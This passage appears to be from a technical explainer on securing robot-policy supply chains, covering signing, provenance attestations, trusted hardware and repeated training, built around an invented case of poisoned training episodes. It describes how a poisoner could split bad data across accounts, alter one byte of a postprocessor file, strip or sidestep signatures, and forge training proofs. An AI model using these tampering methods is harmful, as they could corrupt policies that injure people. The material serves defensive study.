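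The burden falls mainly on honest people. Robot videos often show the inside of somebody's home, and attaching a legal name to them tells strangers who lives there. Even the hub's current, much milder system has drawn complaints. The hub instructs contributors to give Git their account's email address, which Git then writes into every commit for anyone to read. In the forum thread *Allow huggingface noreply email in GPG keys*, a user objected that signing forces people to reveal a verified address, and asked the hub to accept an anonymous one as GitHub does.

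Requiring identity documents may drive hobbyists away. If over 95% of committers to important software projects have never used a free signing key, few people are likely to send a passport scan to share 50 recordings of a black cube. Minors and people without accepted documents would be unable to contribute. A general policy needs data from varied homes and objects, so losing these contributors could make it worse.

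It is also unclear how much protection comes from knowing a signer's identity. ByteDance knew who its intern was, which let the company fire him but didn't prevent the reported interference. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, cites the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, as evidence that signed packages are vulnerable when someone manipulates the holder of the key. The contributor behind it, known as Jia Tan, spent about two years earning the project's trust. Nobody ever established who Jia Tan was, so an identity check might have helped, but an attacker with two years to spare could probably also have produced a convincing identity or recruited a person who had one.

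As a compromise, a trusted third party could check that each contributor is a distinct person and pass on only a pseudonym. This would deal with the twenty accounts and keep names out of the dataset. Holtgrave and colleagues mention a related proposal for software, Speranza, which is meant to keep signers anonymous, but nobody seems to have tried anything similar with robot data. For a public hub, this looks better than requiring legal names. A company that trains policies for machines that can injure people has more reason to want names as well, and it can ask its own suppliers for them without imposing the rule on everyone.

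### The laboratory with 500 episodes

In the invented example, the poisoner's signature is as valid as the other 19. If someone later discovers the 5 bad episodes, the laboratory can use the signature to trace them to his key and account, and can remove his other 20 episodes as well.

He could have made this harder by opening five of the 20 accounts himself, supplying 125 episodes, a quarter of the dataset, and putting one poisoned episode in each account. A laboratory screening for unusual contributors would then see 1 odd episode in 25 from each of his accounts, instead of 5 in 25 from a single account, and removing one account would leave four poisoned episodes in place. An identity check would have limited him to one account, but he could still have uploaded all 5 poisoned episodes through it.

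Signing helps the laboratory more with its own files. If it signs the commit that contains the finished checkpoint, the signature covers the postprocessor files as well as the weights, so a recipient who checks the whole chain will notice a change to either. The merged training set needs more care, because the contributors' signatures don't apply to its files. The laboratory can keep the 20 original repositories and list their commit identifiers in its own signed commit's message, which the signature also covers. An investigator could then check each original, but would still have to repeat the merge or trust the laboratory that it merged those 500 episodes and no others.

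## OpenSSF Model Signing: one signature over a whole release

A signed commit protects a checkpoint only while its Git history comes with it. When people copy policies to other hubs, company servers or the robot's own disk, they usually leave that history behind. OpenSSF's method puts the signature in a separate file that lists the hash of every file in the release, so a recipient can check the release wherever it is copied.

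OpenSSF's AI working group released version 1.0 of model-signing, a Python library and command-line program, on 4 April 2025. Google (2025) announced it jointly with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, and *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) describes it as the result of a year's work. On 25 June 2025 the group published the file format separately, as the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) also acknowledges contributors at Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft.

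Mihai Maruseac, who leads the project, explained the need for a specification on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). Some early users had adopted a test format, and version 1.0 caused them compatibility problems. Others wanted to write their own tools in Go, C++ or Rust.

The newest release of the library appears to be 1.1.1, from 10 October 2025. Its package page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still classifies it as alpha software, although Google called version 1.0 stable. The signature files it writes are marked as format version 1.0. In July 2026 Maruseac expected library version 1.2 "soon". Version 2 has to wait until the group agrees on how to keep several signed statements about a model in one file. One proposal puts each statement on its own line, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could then delete a line. In a robot policy's file, the deleted line could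 be the record of a failed safety test.

### Inside the signature file

The program calls the signature file `model.sig` unless the user chooses another name. It has four layers, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes from the inside out:

1. The *manifest* lists the path and hash of every file. The program can also cut large files into pieces and list a hash for each piece.
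2. The *in-toto statement* wraps the manifest in a standard format for claims about software. A label gives the type of claim, in this case a model signature.
3. The *signed envelope* (its format is called DSSE, for Dead Simple Signing Envelope) holds the statement and the signature. The signature covers the label as well as the statement, so nobody can pass off one kind of claim as another.
4. The *Sigstore bundle* adds what the recipient's software needs for the check, such as a public key or a certificate. Sigstore is an open-source project, also part of OpenSSF, that offers free signing tools and services.

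Anyone can decode the signature file and read the manifest to see what the signature covers.

Red Hat argues that older ways of signing software suit models badly. If a publisher signs the whole release as a single archive, users have to download all of it to check any part. If the publisher signs each file separately, somebody can mix files from different releases. For example, suppose a laboratory trains version 1 of a robot policy on one arm and version 2 on another with different joint ranges. An attacker could combine the version 2 weights with the version 1 postprocessor. Every file would have a valid signature, but the robot would scale its movements wrongly. If the publisher instead signs a manifest that lists the hash of every file in a release, the check fails because no signed manifest contains both hashes.

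### Checking a policy file by file

Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example signs its finished VLA. The program hashes the files in the folder, builds the manifest, signs the statement and writes `model.sig`. It leaves `model.sig` out of the manifest, since a file can't contain its own hash. The laboratory then uploads everything to a hub.

An intruder at the hub changes one byte of the postprocessor's state file. Computers usually store the number 20 in four bytes, written 41 A0 00 00 in hexadecimal. Changing the first byte to 42 turns the number into 80. If this number is the standard deviation of a joint with a mean of 10°, a network output of 0.5 sends the joint to 50° instead of 20°.

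The table shows what a recipient's computer finds. The hashes are invented, and the names of the two state files are shorter than LeRobot's real ones.

| File | Contents | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | description of the network | 5c1e… | 5c1e… |
| `model.safetensors` | weights | 9a40… | 9a40… |
| `train_config.json` | training settings | c8f2… | c8f2… |
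| `policy_preprocessor.json` | steps before the network | 03bd… | 03bd… |
| `pre_state.safetensors` | numbers for those steps | 71ea… | 71ea… |
| `policy_postprocessor.json` | steps after the network | b659… | b659… |
| `post_state.safetensors` | numbers for those steps | 27d8… | **e613…** |

The program carries out the check in this order:

1. It compares the signer's key or identity with the one the recipient specified. They match.
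2. It checks the signature on the statement. This is valid, because the intruder hasn't touched `model.sig`.
3. It hashes all seven files again and compares the results with the manifest. The last one differs, so the program rejects the release.

Unlike Git's `verify-commit`, this program also hashes the large files. If the intruder puts the new hash into the manifest, step 2 fails, and if he signs the altered manifest with his own key, step 1 fails. Verification also fails if he deletes a file. Red Hat removed `config.json` from a signed language model and got the error "Signature mismatch".

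The intruder's best option is to delete `model.sig`, because a recipient who checks signatures only when they are present will accept the unsigned release.

The checking program can also give the wrong result. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, a bug in the first stable version made the command-line program report success and return a success exit code after a failed check, so an automatic pipeline would have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed this. An unaltered model can also fail the check if Git has fetched only the small pointer files, which have different hashes from the real weights. IBM, which signs some of its Granite language models, tells users to make sure that Git has fetched the weights first.

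### Keys, certificates and logins

The signature format is the same whichever kind of key the signer uses, but the signer and the recipient have different things to look after:

| | Bare key | Certificate from an authority | Sigstore login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer must protect | private key | private key | login account |
| Recipient must already have | signer's public key | authority's certificate | signer's identity and login provider |
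| Independent record of signing time | no | no | yes |
| Signing needs an internet connection | no | no | yes |

A bare key is the simplest choice for a small laboratory whose partners can collect the public key in person. Since version 1.1.0, the private key can also stay inside a USB security key or similar device, which computes the signature. A thief then can't copy the key from a disk and has to steal or take over the device.

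Certificates suit organisations that already run a certificate authority. A company can give each engineer a separate key, and its customers need only the authority's certificate to check all their signatures. A signer can also issue her own certificate, but it gives a recipient no more assurance than a bare key. NVIDIA uses a certificate for its model catalogue, NGC. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download this certificate from the catalogue's own server. A first-time user therefore has no protection against an intruder who controls that server, as with checksums from a compromised hub.

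Maruseac recommends the third option, which Sigstore calls keyless signing. A key does exist, but only briefly:

1. The program generates a new key pair and opens a web page, where the signer logs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
2. The login provider issues a token, a short-lived signed statement that this person controls, for example, Ana's email address.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the new public key to that address. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
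4. The program signs the statement. Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, records the signature and the certificate.
5. The program saves the certificate and the log entry in `model.sig` and discards the private key.

A recipient may check the policy a year later, after the certificate has expired. The time in the log entry shows that Ana signed while the certificate was still valid.

The log is a hash tree, like the one for episodes described earlier, so `model.sig` needs only about 30 hashes to prove that the log contains Ana's entry, even if the log has a billion entries. If the operator removed or changed an old entry, the root would change, and anyone with an earlier copy of the log could prove the change.

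Sigstore's main argument for the log is that a rogue insider can't secretly release models under the company's name, but this only helps if somebody reads the log. Sigstore tells signers to watch for entries under their own identity and is developing a program to do this automatically. A robotics company might set that up, but a hobbyist with one policy probably won't. She might also dislike that signing with a personal login permanently puts her email address in a public log. Organisations can run a private Sigstore service instead, but then outsiders can't watch its log.

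### Naming the expected signer

Anyone with a Google account can put a valid Sigstore signature on any folder, including one that contains a poisoned policy. Checking that a signature is valid therefore helps only if the recipient has already decided whose signature she wants. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), likewise has recipients decide whether they trust an identity before they check the signature.

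For Sigstore signatures, the program enforces this by requiring the recipient to supply both an identity and a login provider. According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, checking has no sensible default. IBM's instructions, for example, specify an email address for the Granite team and IBM's own login service. The provider matters because an email address is only as reliable as the service that confirmed it.

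A laboratory can have an automated job on GitHub, rather than a person, sign each new checkpoint. The certificate then identifies the signer by the job's file, repository and branch. This is often more informative than an employee's email address because it shows which process released the policy. However, anyone who can edit the job can sign a policy as the laboratory.

As with hashes and public keys, the recipient also has to get the signer's correct identity from a source the hub doesn't control, so they can't rely on the model card next to the policy.

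A policy can carry a valid signature from the expected signer and still be the wrong policy. If the laboratory has signed ten policies for different arms, an intruder can swap one for another, along with its `model.sig`, and the check will presumably succeed. The intruder can also serve last year's version, which the laboratory withdrew because it dropped things. To prevent this, Kliukovkin (2026) proposes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that operators also record the hash of the manifest they expect, much like pinning a commit. The operator then has to update that hash with every release, but this seems worth the trouble for a machine that moves heavy objects.

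### Stolen keys and accounts

A stolen key defeats OMS as it defeats signed commits. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes the same limit in a different standard, which releases encrypted weights only to approved machines. How well a signer can recover from a theft depends on the kind of key.

If a thief copies the laboratory's bare key in March and the laboratory notices in June, the thief can claim that his policy dates from February, because a signature made with a bare key contains no independent record of when it was made. The laboratory has to tell every recipient to stop trusting the key, check its genuine releases against its own copies, and sign them again with a new key. A factory robot that nobody updates will keep accepting the thief's policies.

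A certificate authority can revoke a stolen certificate by publishing a notice that it's no longer valid. This works only if the recipient's software checks for such notices. NVIDIA's instructions for verifying a model require the user to supply a certificate but include no step for checking whether NVIDIA has revoked it. Revocation also creates a problem for old releases, because without a reliable signing time, recipients must either reject everything signed with that certificate or accept anything the thief signed along with the laboratory's own releases.

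In the podcast, Maruseac says that with Sigstore, signers no longer have to worry about leaked keys and revocation. He is right about the keys, because a thief who finds one an hour later can't use it once the certificate has expired. But a thief who takes over Ana's email account can log in as her and get new certificates, so she has to protect the account instead. Most people probably protect their main account better than a key file on a shared workstation, since they use the account every day and providers offer second factors and warnings about strange logins.

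Once Ana has her account back, she can also search the log for every signature made under her name between March and June and pick out the ones she didn't make. Recipients can keep trusting her signatures from before March, because the times come from the log and the thief can't backdate a signature.

Ana can't withdraw the false signatures, though. Revoking certificates that have already expired has no effect, and the log doesn't allow deletions. If a recipient checks one of the thief's policies, verification will still succeed, because the identity matches and the certificate was valid when the thief signed. The documented command accepts an identity and a provider, but not a cut-off date or a list of bad releases. Ana would have to publish such a list, and recipients would have to check their downloads against it.

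### Files left outside the signature

A valid signature verifies only the files that the manifest lists. Some omissions are harmless. IBM's instructions leave out Git's own files, which have no effect on the model, and an example in the library's documentation leaves out the README.

Others are more dangerous, and the software makes them easy to miss. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded which files the signer chose to ignore, and the checking program can skip those files automatically. If a laboratory leaves out the postprocessor's state file because customers recalibrate their own arms, every customer's check will succeed whatever numbers that file contains. A customer could discover the omission by reading the signed list, but few will after the program reports success. It would be safer to sign a separate release for each calibrated arm, or to have the robot's software refuse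 any file that isn't in the manifest.

Version 1.1.0 also added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. Recipients may turn it on to avoid an error about a stray log file, but an attacker can then add files without failing the check. This matters if the policy's software looks for an optional file by name.

A manifest also can't cover files outside the folder. If the preprocessor's configuration makes the software fetch a tokenizer from the hub, the signature protects the tokenizer's name but not its contents.

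The scaling numbers show how much damage one unsigned file can do. If somebody changes the mean in the postprocessor's formula, $a = \mu + \sigma z$, to $\mu'$ and the standard deviation to $\sigma'$, the error in the command is

$$a' - a = (\mu' - \mu) + (\sigma' - \sigma)\,z.$$

Changing the mean adds the same error to every command. If the base joint of an arm is off by 5° and the gripper is 40 cm from it, the gripper lands about 3.5 cm to one side, enough to miss a small cube or hit whatever is next to it. Changing the standard deviation is harder to spot. If it goes from 20° to 25°, the error is only half a degree when $z = 0.1$ but 10° when $z = 2$. A short test near the arm's average posture would look normal, and large errors would appear only when the arm moved far from that posture.

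The preprocessor's numbers also matter. With a mean of 10° and a standard deviation of 20°, a joint at 30° reaches the network as $(30 - 10)/20 = 1$. If the standard deviation is 80° instead, the network gets 0.25, as if the joint were at 15°.

A signature on the weights alone stays valid throughout. The network still processes its input as its trainers intended, and the error arises before or after it. The robot's resulting behavior is harder to predict. A policy with a camera view of the gripper may correct part of the error, or it may move the robot into postures that never occurred in training and behave erratically.

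This follows from arithmetic and needs no robot experiment, but Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, measured a similar weakness in language and vision-language models. They altered the small program and settings file that process a model's output, without changing the weights. In their main test of five models, the manipulation succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence. Signing the whole release blocks it, but with a signature that covered the weights and not the two altered files, it still succeeded in 75% to 82% of cases.

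The first two figures come from experiments, while the last claim follows from how signatures work. The drop under partial signing is harder to explain, because a check that never reads the altered files shouldn't hinder the manipulation. Arif and colleagues attribute such variation to how the software displays, parses and filters the output, so the drop shouldn't be read as partial protection. Their experiments used harmless changes, such as an added banner, and didn't include robots. A robot's scaling files may be an even easier target, since an attacker needs to change only a number.

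### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has the longest record of signing its models. It says it has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025, a month before the first stable release of the software. It also claims to be the first major model hub to sign its models. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge, and users can check the signatures themselves. IBM also publishes signatures for Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

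Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, is less far along. In July 2026 Maruseac said that his group had been working with Kaggle to add signatures. Kaggle's upload software would sign each model, and its servers would check the signature. He listed wider adoption by hubs and machine-learning frameworks as part of the remaining work. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from, and that companies rarely record how they alter models after downloading them.

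Fewer organisations seem to check signatures than make them. In July 2026, Kliukovkin found that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models but that checking at deployment remains manual. He studied Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs on groups of servers. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that checks a model's signature and, if the check fails, stops the program that uses the model from starting. The add-on was in alpha when Sigstore announced it, and it only acts on programs that someone has labelled for checking.

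Kliukovkin wants to build the check into KServe, a system for running models on Kubernetes, at the point where it downloads them. In his tests, rereading the files to hash them after the download added up to 53% to the delivery time, while hashing them as they arrived added less than 0.1%. His design was still under review. It checks each model only once, so someone with access to the same storage could change the files afterwards.

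A robot in a laboratory usually loads its policy from an ordinary computer, where none of this applies. The robot's user can still download the policy, run the checking program on the folder, and start the robot from that folder. Starting it from the hub address instead could fetch a newer, unchecked version.

### Signed robot policies and datasets

It is unclear whether anyone has released a robot policy with an OMS signature. NVIDIA's rule covers everything it publishes in NGC, so any robot policy it publishes there should have one. In its announcement, NVIDIA mentions that a compromised model could damage equipment or injure people, but its examples are an object detector for dashboard cameras and a language model. IBM's Granite signatures are for language models. Most community robot policies are on Hugging Face, where the publisher would have to sign them and upload the signature file.

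Dataset signing is less developed than model signing. Maruseac and colleagues named it as the next step in April 2025, and Maruseac still described it as future work in July 2026. The library could already sign a LeRobot dataset, because it treats a model as a folder of files, but the signature would label the dataset as a model. One signature over the whole folder would cover the instructions and episode boundaries along with the video.

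Searching the hub's robot repositories for files named `model.sig` would largely answer the question. The search would miss signatures saved under other filenames, and each file found would still need to be checked against the identity of the laboratory that supposedly signed it.

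## Provenance attestations: linking a checkpoint to its training data

Suppose the laboratory signs its merged dataset of 500 episodes and also signs the finished checkpoint. A recipient can verify from the signatures that the laboratory approved both, but not that it trained the checkpoint on that dataset. Both signatures would still be valid if the laboratory had trained on 700 episodes and published only 500, or had uploaded last month's checkpoint by mistake. Inspecting the weights won't settle the question, because training mixes the influence of all the episodes into the same numbers.

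A signature on a model does not show how the publisher produced it, a limit that Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge in their own signing scheme. To learn how the model was produced, the recipient needs a separate signed statement about the training run, called a provenance attestation.

### A record of one training run

A provenance attestation has a subject (the files it describes, identified by their hashes), a type of claim, the claim itself and a signer. The open-source framework in-toto defines a format for the subject, type and claim, which the OpenSSF signature file also uses. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, defines a type of claim that describes how a program was built.

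SLSA's fields are meant for software, but the laboratory could fill them in for its training run as follows, with invented hashes:

| Part | Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | `subject` | the seven checkpoint files, including `model.safetensors` (9a40…) and `post_state.safetensors` (27d8…) |
| Type of claim | `predicateType` | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
| Claim | `buildType` | fine-tuning with LeRobot |
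| | `externalParameters` | 20,000 steps, 64 frames per step, random seed 7 |
| | `resolvedDependencies` | base weights (41d7…), merged dataset (e08b…), training code (7f32…) |
| | `builder` | the laboratory's training server |
| Signer | in the envelope around the statement | the laboratory's key |

The laboratory states that its server ran code 7f32… on base weights 41d7… and dataset e08b…, and that the run produced these seven files.

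It also signs a record of the merge, with the merged dataset, e08b…, as the subject and the 20 contributors' datasets as the dependencies. Because e08b… is the output of the merge and an input to the training, the two records form a chain. Someone with a copy of the checkpoint can hash its files, find the training record, and follow the hashes back to the 20 datasets.

According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches subjects only by hash. Renaming a dataset therefore doesn't break the chain, and an unrelated dataset with the same name doesn't become part of it. A record may list several kinds of hash for one file, and a match on any of them is enough. If the recipient's software accepts both SHA-1 and SHA-256, an attacker only has to defeat SHA-1, so the recipient should decide beforehand which kinds to accept.

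The `train_config.json` file in a LeRobot checkpoint can't replace these hashes, because such a file typically identifies the dataset only by name.

### What software builders already do

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, trace in-toto to 2019, when it recorded each step in making a program as a separate signed file. A user could then check that the expected steps had produced the download. The project owner can also specify who may carry out each step and in what order.

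In the laboratory's case, such a rule might require Ana to sign the merge record and the training server to sign the training record, with the same dataset hash in both. The check fails if an intruder adds ten episodes to the stored dataset between the two steps, because the training record then lists a different hash. It still passes if Ana adds the episodes herself during the merge, because all the hashes match.

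SLSA grades how hard it is to forge a record. Its *Build* track has levels 0 to 3, and level 0 has no requirements. The right-hand column below adapts levels 1 to 3 to robot training, which SLSA itself doesn't do.

| Level | Requirement for software | Equivalent for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of the build exists, possibly unsigned or incomplete | The training script writes a record automatically |
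| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | A training service signs it, not the laboratory |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the user's build steps | The training script can't read or use the service's key |

SLSA describes a level 1 record as "trivial to bypass or forge". Forging a level 2 record takes a deliberate attack. The attack may still be easy, but having to make one deters people who could lose their jobs over it, such as ByteDance's intern. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders and people with stolen credentials from tampering with a build while it runs.

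A laboratory that trains on its own workstation can reach only level 1, because level 2 requires a hosted platform. The machines that Hugging Face rents to LeRobot users would be an obvious place to generate better records.

Developers have only begun to apply provenance attestations to models. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) mentions some early use of SLSA for fine-tuning. SLSA's *Tracks*, a working draft, lists tracks for builds, source code, build environments and third-party dependencies, but none for training.

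More seriously, even a level 3 record may be incomplete. The documentation of a programming library for SLSA records, *package v1*, describes the list of dependencies as "best effort, at least through SLSA Build L3". A software team can often tolerate a missing entry, but if that entry is a robot dataset later found to contain poisoned data, a search of the records will not find the policies trained on it.

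### Proposals for machine learning

CoSAI recommends that model producers sign claims about their models. A claim may concern integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this model came from process P with inputs I) or some other property, such as a test score. Each claim is attested by an identity A, and recipients trust A less if the claim turns out to be false.

Provenance attestations work best when the signer has a reputation to lose. A false training record would seriously damage NVIDIA's reputation, while a hobbyist who signed one could open a new account.

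CoSAI describes three stages of adoption. An organisation first signs its models, then links each model's signature to those of the models and datasets it was built on, and finally publishes detailed records that software can check against a policy. The OpenSSF library covers the first stage, and CoSAI's September 2025 paper mentions signed provenance records as an aim for later releases. The paper also warns that partners will be at different stages, so a laboratory with excellent records may still depend on a base model that has none.

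An insider can alter a checkpoint after training and before publication, so CoSAI's paper recommends signing it as soon as training ends and again at publication. If the weights' hashes differ between the two records, someone changed the weights in between. The change may be harmless, such as a format conversion, but there should be a record of that too.

Another option is a bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a product. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, notes that two software formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now include models and datasets. One tool that generates such lists distinguishes entries that somebody declared from those it inferred and those it could not resolve. Robot datasets could use the same distinction, because whoever merges datasets often knows where some of the episodes came from and has to guess about the rest. Koch warns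 against treating any of these documents as proof that a system is safe.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the most detailed format, a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to every output of the model. It is an individual's Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and not a standard. The draft is dated 31 March 2026, with a listed expiry date of 2 October 2026.

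For the link between data and weights, Sharif's scheme works like this:

1. The trainer builds a hash tree over the documents in the training data.
2. The trainer signs a record that contains the root, the number of documents, their licences and the result of any screening for poison.
3. After training, the trainer signs a second record with the hash of the weights and the hash of the first record.
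4. With the tree, the trainer can later prove that a particular document was in the dataset.

Sharif's examples are language models, but a laboratory could use episodes in place of documents. In the invented example, the screening missed all 5 poisoned episodes, so its result might well read "0 flagged" and still carry a valid signature. The draft names false claims about training data as a threat. Its signatures make such a claim easier to attribute to someone, but steps 1 to 3 don't force a trainer to use the data in the tree. A trainer could build the tree over a clean dataset, train on a different one, and sign both records.

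Meiklejohn and colleagues' scheme lets a trainer keep the dataset secret and still answer questions about it. The trainer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of the dataset without revealing them. The commitment is again the root of a hash tree, with two changes. First, the position of each entry depends on a secret key, although the trainer can prove that she computed any given entry's position correctly. Second, each occupied position holds a hash of the entry together with a random number, so that outsiders can't test guesses against it. The trainer can show that an episode is in the dataset by revealing what its position holds, or that it isn't by proving that the position is empty.

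The hub could therefore send the 5 poisoned episodes to a company with a private dataset and ask whether it had used them. The company could answer with a proof for each episode and disclose nothing about its others. The method is also fast. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' tests, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. For robot data, hashing the video would take far longer than any other step.

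However, an episode counts as present only if its bytes match exactly. A company that re-encoded all its video could prove that the 5 original files were absent from its dataset, even though it had trained on the same pictures and actions. Meiklejohn and colleagues also point out that their commitment, like Sharif's tree, doesn't prove that the trainer used the data in it, and they leave that problem to future work.

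### Three reasons to believe a record

All these proposals need some reason to think that the record matches what happened. A recipient can rely on the trainer's signature, on protected hardware, or on a repetition of the training:

| Reason to believe it | Whom the recipient has to trust | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer signed it | the trainer | almost none | the trainer can lie or leave things out |
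| A TEE reported what it ran | the chip's maker and whoever approved the training program | some extra computing time | graphics processors and physical attacks |
| Somebody repeated the training | whoever repeated it, unless she does so herself | up to a second training run, and access to the data | results rarely match exactly |

As Kainan and Hershman point out, a valid signature doesn't show that a record is complete or true. Still, many trainers have no motive to lie. A laboratory can rely on its own records to check next year what it trained on this year, and so can partners who already trust it with their data. The signature also stops the laboratory from quietly rewriting an embarrassing record, at least if somebody else kept a copy. The trainer's word is least useful in a dispute, for instance when a company denies having used a banned or stolen dataset.

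### Training inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program it ran. In simplified form, a recipient can use it to check a training run as follows:

1. The processor loads the training program into protected memory and hashes it. The owner of the computer can't read or change that memory through ordinary software.
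2. The protected program creates a new key pair.
3. The processor signs the program's hash together with the new public key, using a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The program trains the policy, then signs a record of its inputs and outputs with the new private key.
5. The recipient checks the manufacturer's certificate, compares the program's hash with the one she expects, and checks the signature on the record.

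If all of this succeeds, the record came from the program she expected and was not written by hand. Somebody still has to read that program to judge whether it records its inputs accurately. A script that downloads extra episodes without listing them would also get a valid signature, though under a different program hash.

Atlas, which Spoczynski and colleagues developed at Intel Labs, applies this idea to the whole sequence from data preparation to deployment. Before each step, a client program checks the hashes of the inputs against a log of expected values. After the step, it signs a record that includes the hashes of its inputs' records, which links the steps into a chain. A public log based on Sigstore's Rekor stores this chain. A verifier checks the signatures and file hashes, then the reports from the protected hardware, and then the earlier steps as far back as the verifier's policy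 requires.

In preliminary performance tests, the researchers used Atlas while fine-tuning the small language model BERT and a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Atlas increased training time by less than 8%. They also cite a separate system that fine-tuned Llama 2, a larger language model, in Intel's protected environments with less than 10% overhead.

It is less clear how well this would work for robot policies. Atlas relies on Intel's TDX, which protects a virtual machine on the main processor, but laboratories train VLAs on graphics processors. Spoczynski and colleagues say that Atlas protects data transferred between the two, but that attesting the graphics processor itself remains difficult, though they expect newer hardware to help. Sharif's draft has a field for a report from one such chip, NVIDIA's H100, but only in its record of where a model runs.

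Atlas also excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from timing, power use or similar traces. This exclusion is reasonable when a laboratory rents machines and worries about the rental company's staff reading its data over the network. It matters much more when the recipient distrusts the laboratory, which may have the computer on a desk and plenty of time to take it apart. That recipient would want the training to happen on a third party's machines.

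In the hypothetical example, a protected training run would not exclude the 5 poisoned episodes, but it would rule out someone secretly adding a sixth during training.

### Repeating the training

If a software build is reproducible, the same source code produces the same bytes, so anyone can check the build record by rebuilding the program and comparing hashes. SLSA accepts a later rebuild of this kind as the basis for a level 2 record.

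Training a policy rarely produces the same bytes twice. Some causes are easy to control. The software shuffles the frames and may start parts of the network from random values, but anyone who knows the random number generator's seed can reproduce both the shuffling and the initial values.

Rounding is harder to control. A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each number, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps four digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000, it gets 1000.4, which it rounds to 1000, and the second 0.4 is lost the same way. If it starts with the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, then 1000.8, which it rounds to 1001. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of small units, and for some operations the order of the additions depends on which unit finishes first.

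Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences can grow. If a difference of one part in 100 million grew by 1% per step, it would be as large as the weights themselves after about 1,850 steps. The real growth rate varies between networks, and some differences shrink, but a single changed digit in the weights is enough to change the hash.

Engineers can force a fixed order of operations, though this slows training somewhat. Even then, they can expect identical results only with the same type of processor, the same software versions and, for robot data, the same video decoder. A careful laboratory could record all of this and keep a copy of the software. Exact repetition is a more realistic goal for robot laboratories than for most of the field, because fine-tuning a small VLA on 500 episodes can take hours on one graphics processor, while training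 a large language model takes months on thousands.

When a training run can't be repeated exactly, the verifier has to accept results that are close. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues used this idea to let a model's owner prove that it had trained the model, in case a thief claimed it. The owner saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training steps from the saved weights, and checks that the result is within a set distance of the next saved weights. They argued that faking such a history would take a thief at least as much work as real training.

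Suppose the laboratory saves its policy every 100 steps, which gives 200 intervals, and a verifier repeats 10 of them at random, using 5% of the original training compute. If the laboratory used undeclared data in 20 intervals, she has about a 66% chance of picking at least one of them, but her chance falls to 5% if it did so in only one. Even then, she detects the undeclared data only if it pushes the result outside the permitted distance. If all episodes are equally long, the 5 poisoned ones supply 1% of the frames, which is less than one frame in an average batch of 64. Leaving them out of the declared data might change an interval's result by no more than ordinary rounding does.

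Zhang, Liu and colleagues refuted the argument that forgery takes at least as much computation as training in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022). They showed that a forger can use much less by starting with the finished weights and adjusting data points slightly until they appear to lead there. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had invented proof-of-learning, found attacks that took even less computation and worked across different verifier settings. They concluded that nobody can make the check provably secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

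Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud in which the trainer gives a verifier a transcript meant to show that a particular dataset and training program produced the model. They also cite work by Baluta and colleagues from the same year on when an intermediate checkpoint can be forged. Both approaches require the verifier to see the entire training set. This isn't a problem for public robot data, but a company might refuse to share recordings from customers' homes.

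Zero-knowledge proofs let a trainer prove that she carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Researchers have produced them for simple statistical models and some neural networks, but Meiklejohn and colleagues report that no such system has yet handled large models with acceptable proof sizes and running times. Even a perfect proof would only confirm which data went into the policy. It would not rule out a backdoor, because faithfully repeating the training on poisoned data would reproduce it.

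### Recalling the five poisoned episodes

Suppose somebody discovers the 5 poisoned episodes six months after the laboratory published its policy. They are in dataset 14, from the fourteenth of the 20 contributors. By then other people have built on the laboratory's files, and the following signed records exist:

| Record | Signer | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laboratory | contributors' datasets 1 to 20 | Lab-500 |
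| 2 | laboratory | base weights, Lab-500 | policy A |
| 3 | university | Lab-500, 1,000 episodes of its own | Uni-1500 |
| 4 | university | base weights, Uni-1500 | policy B |
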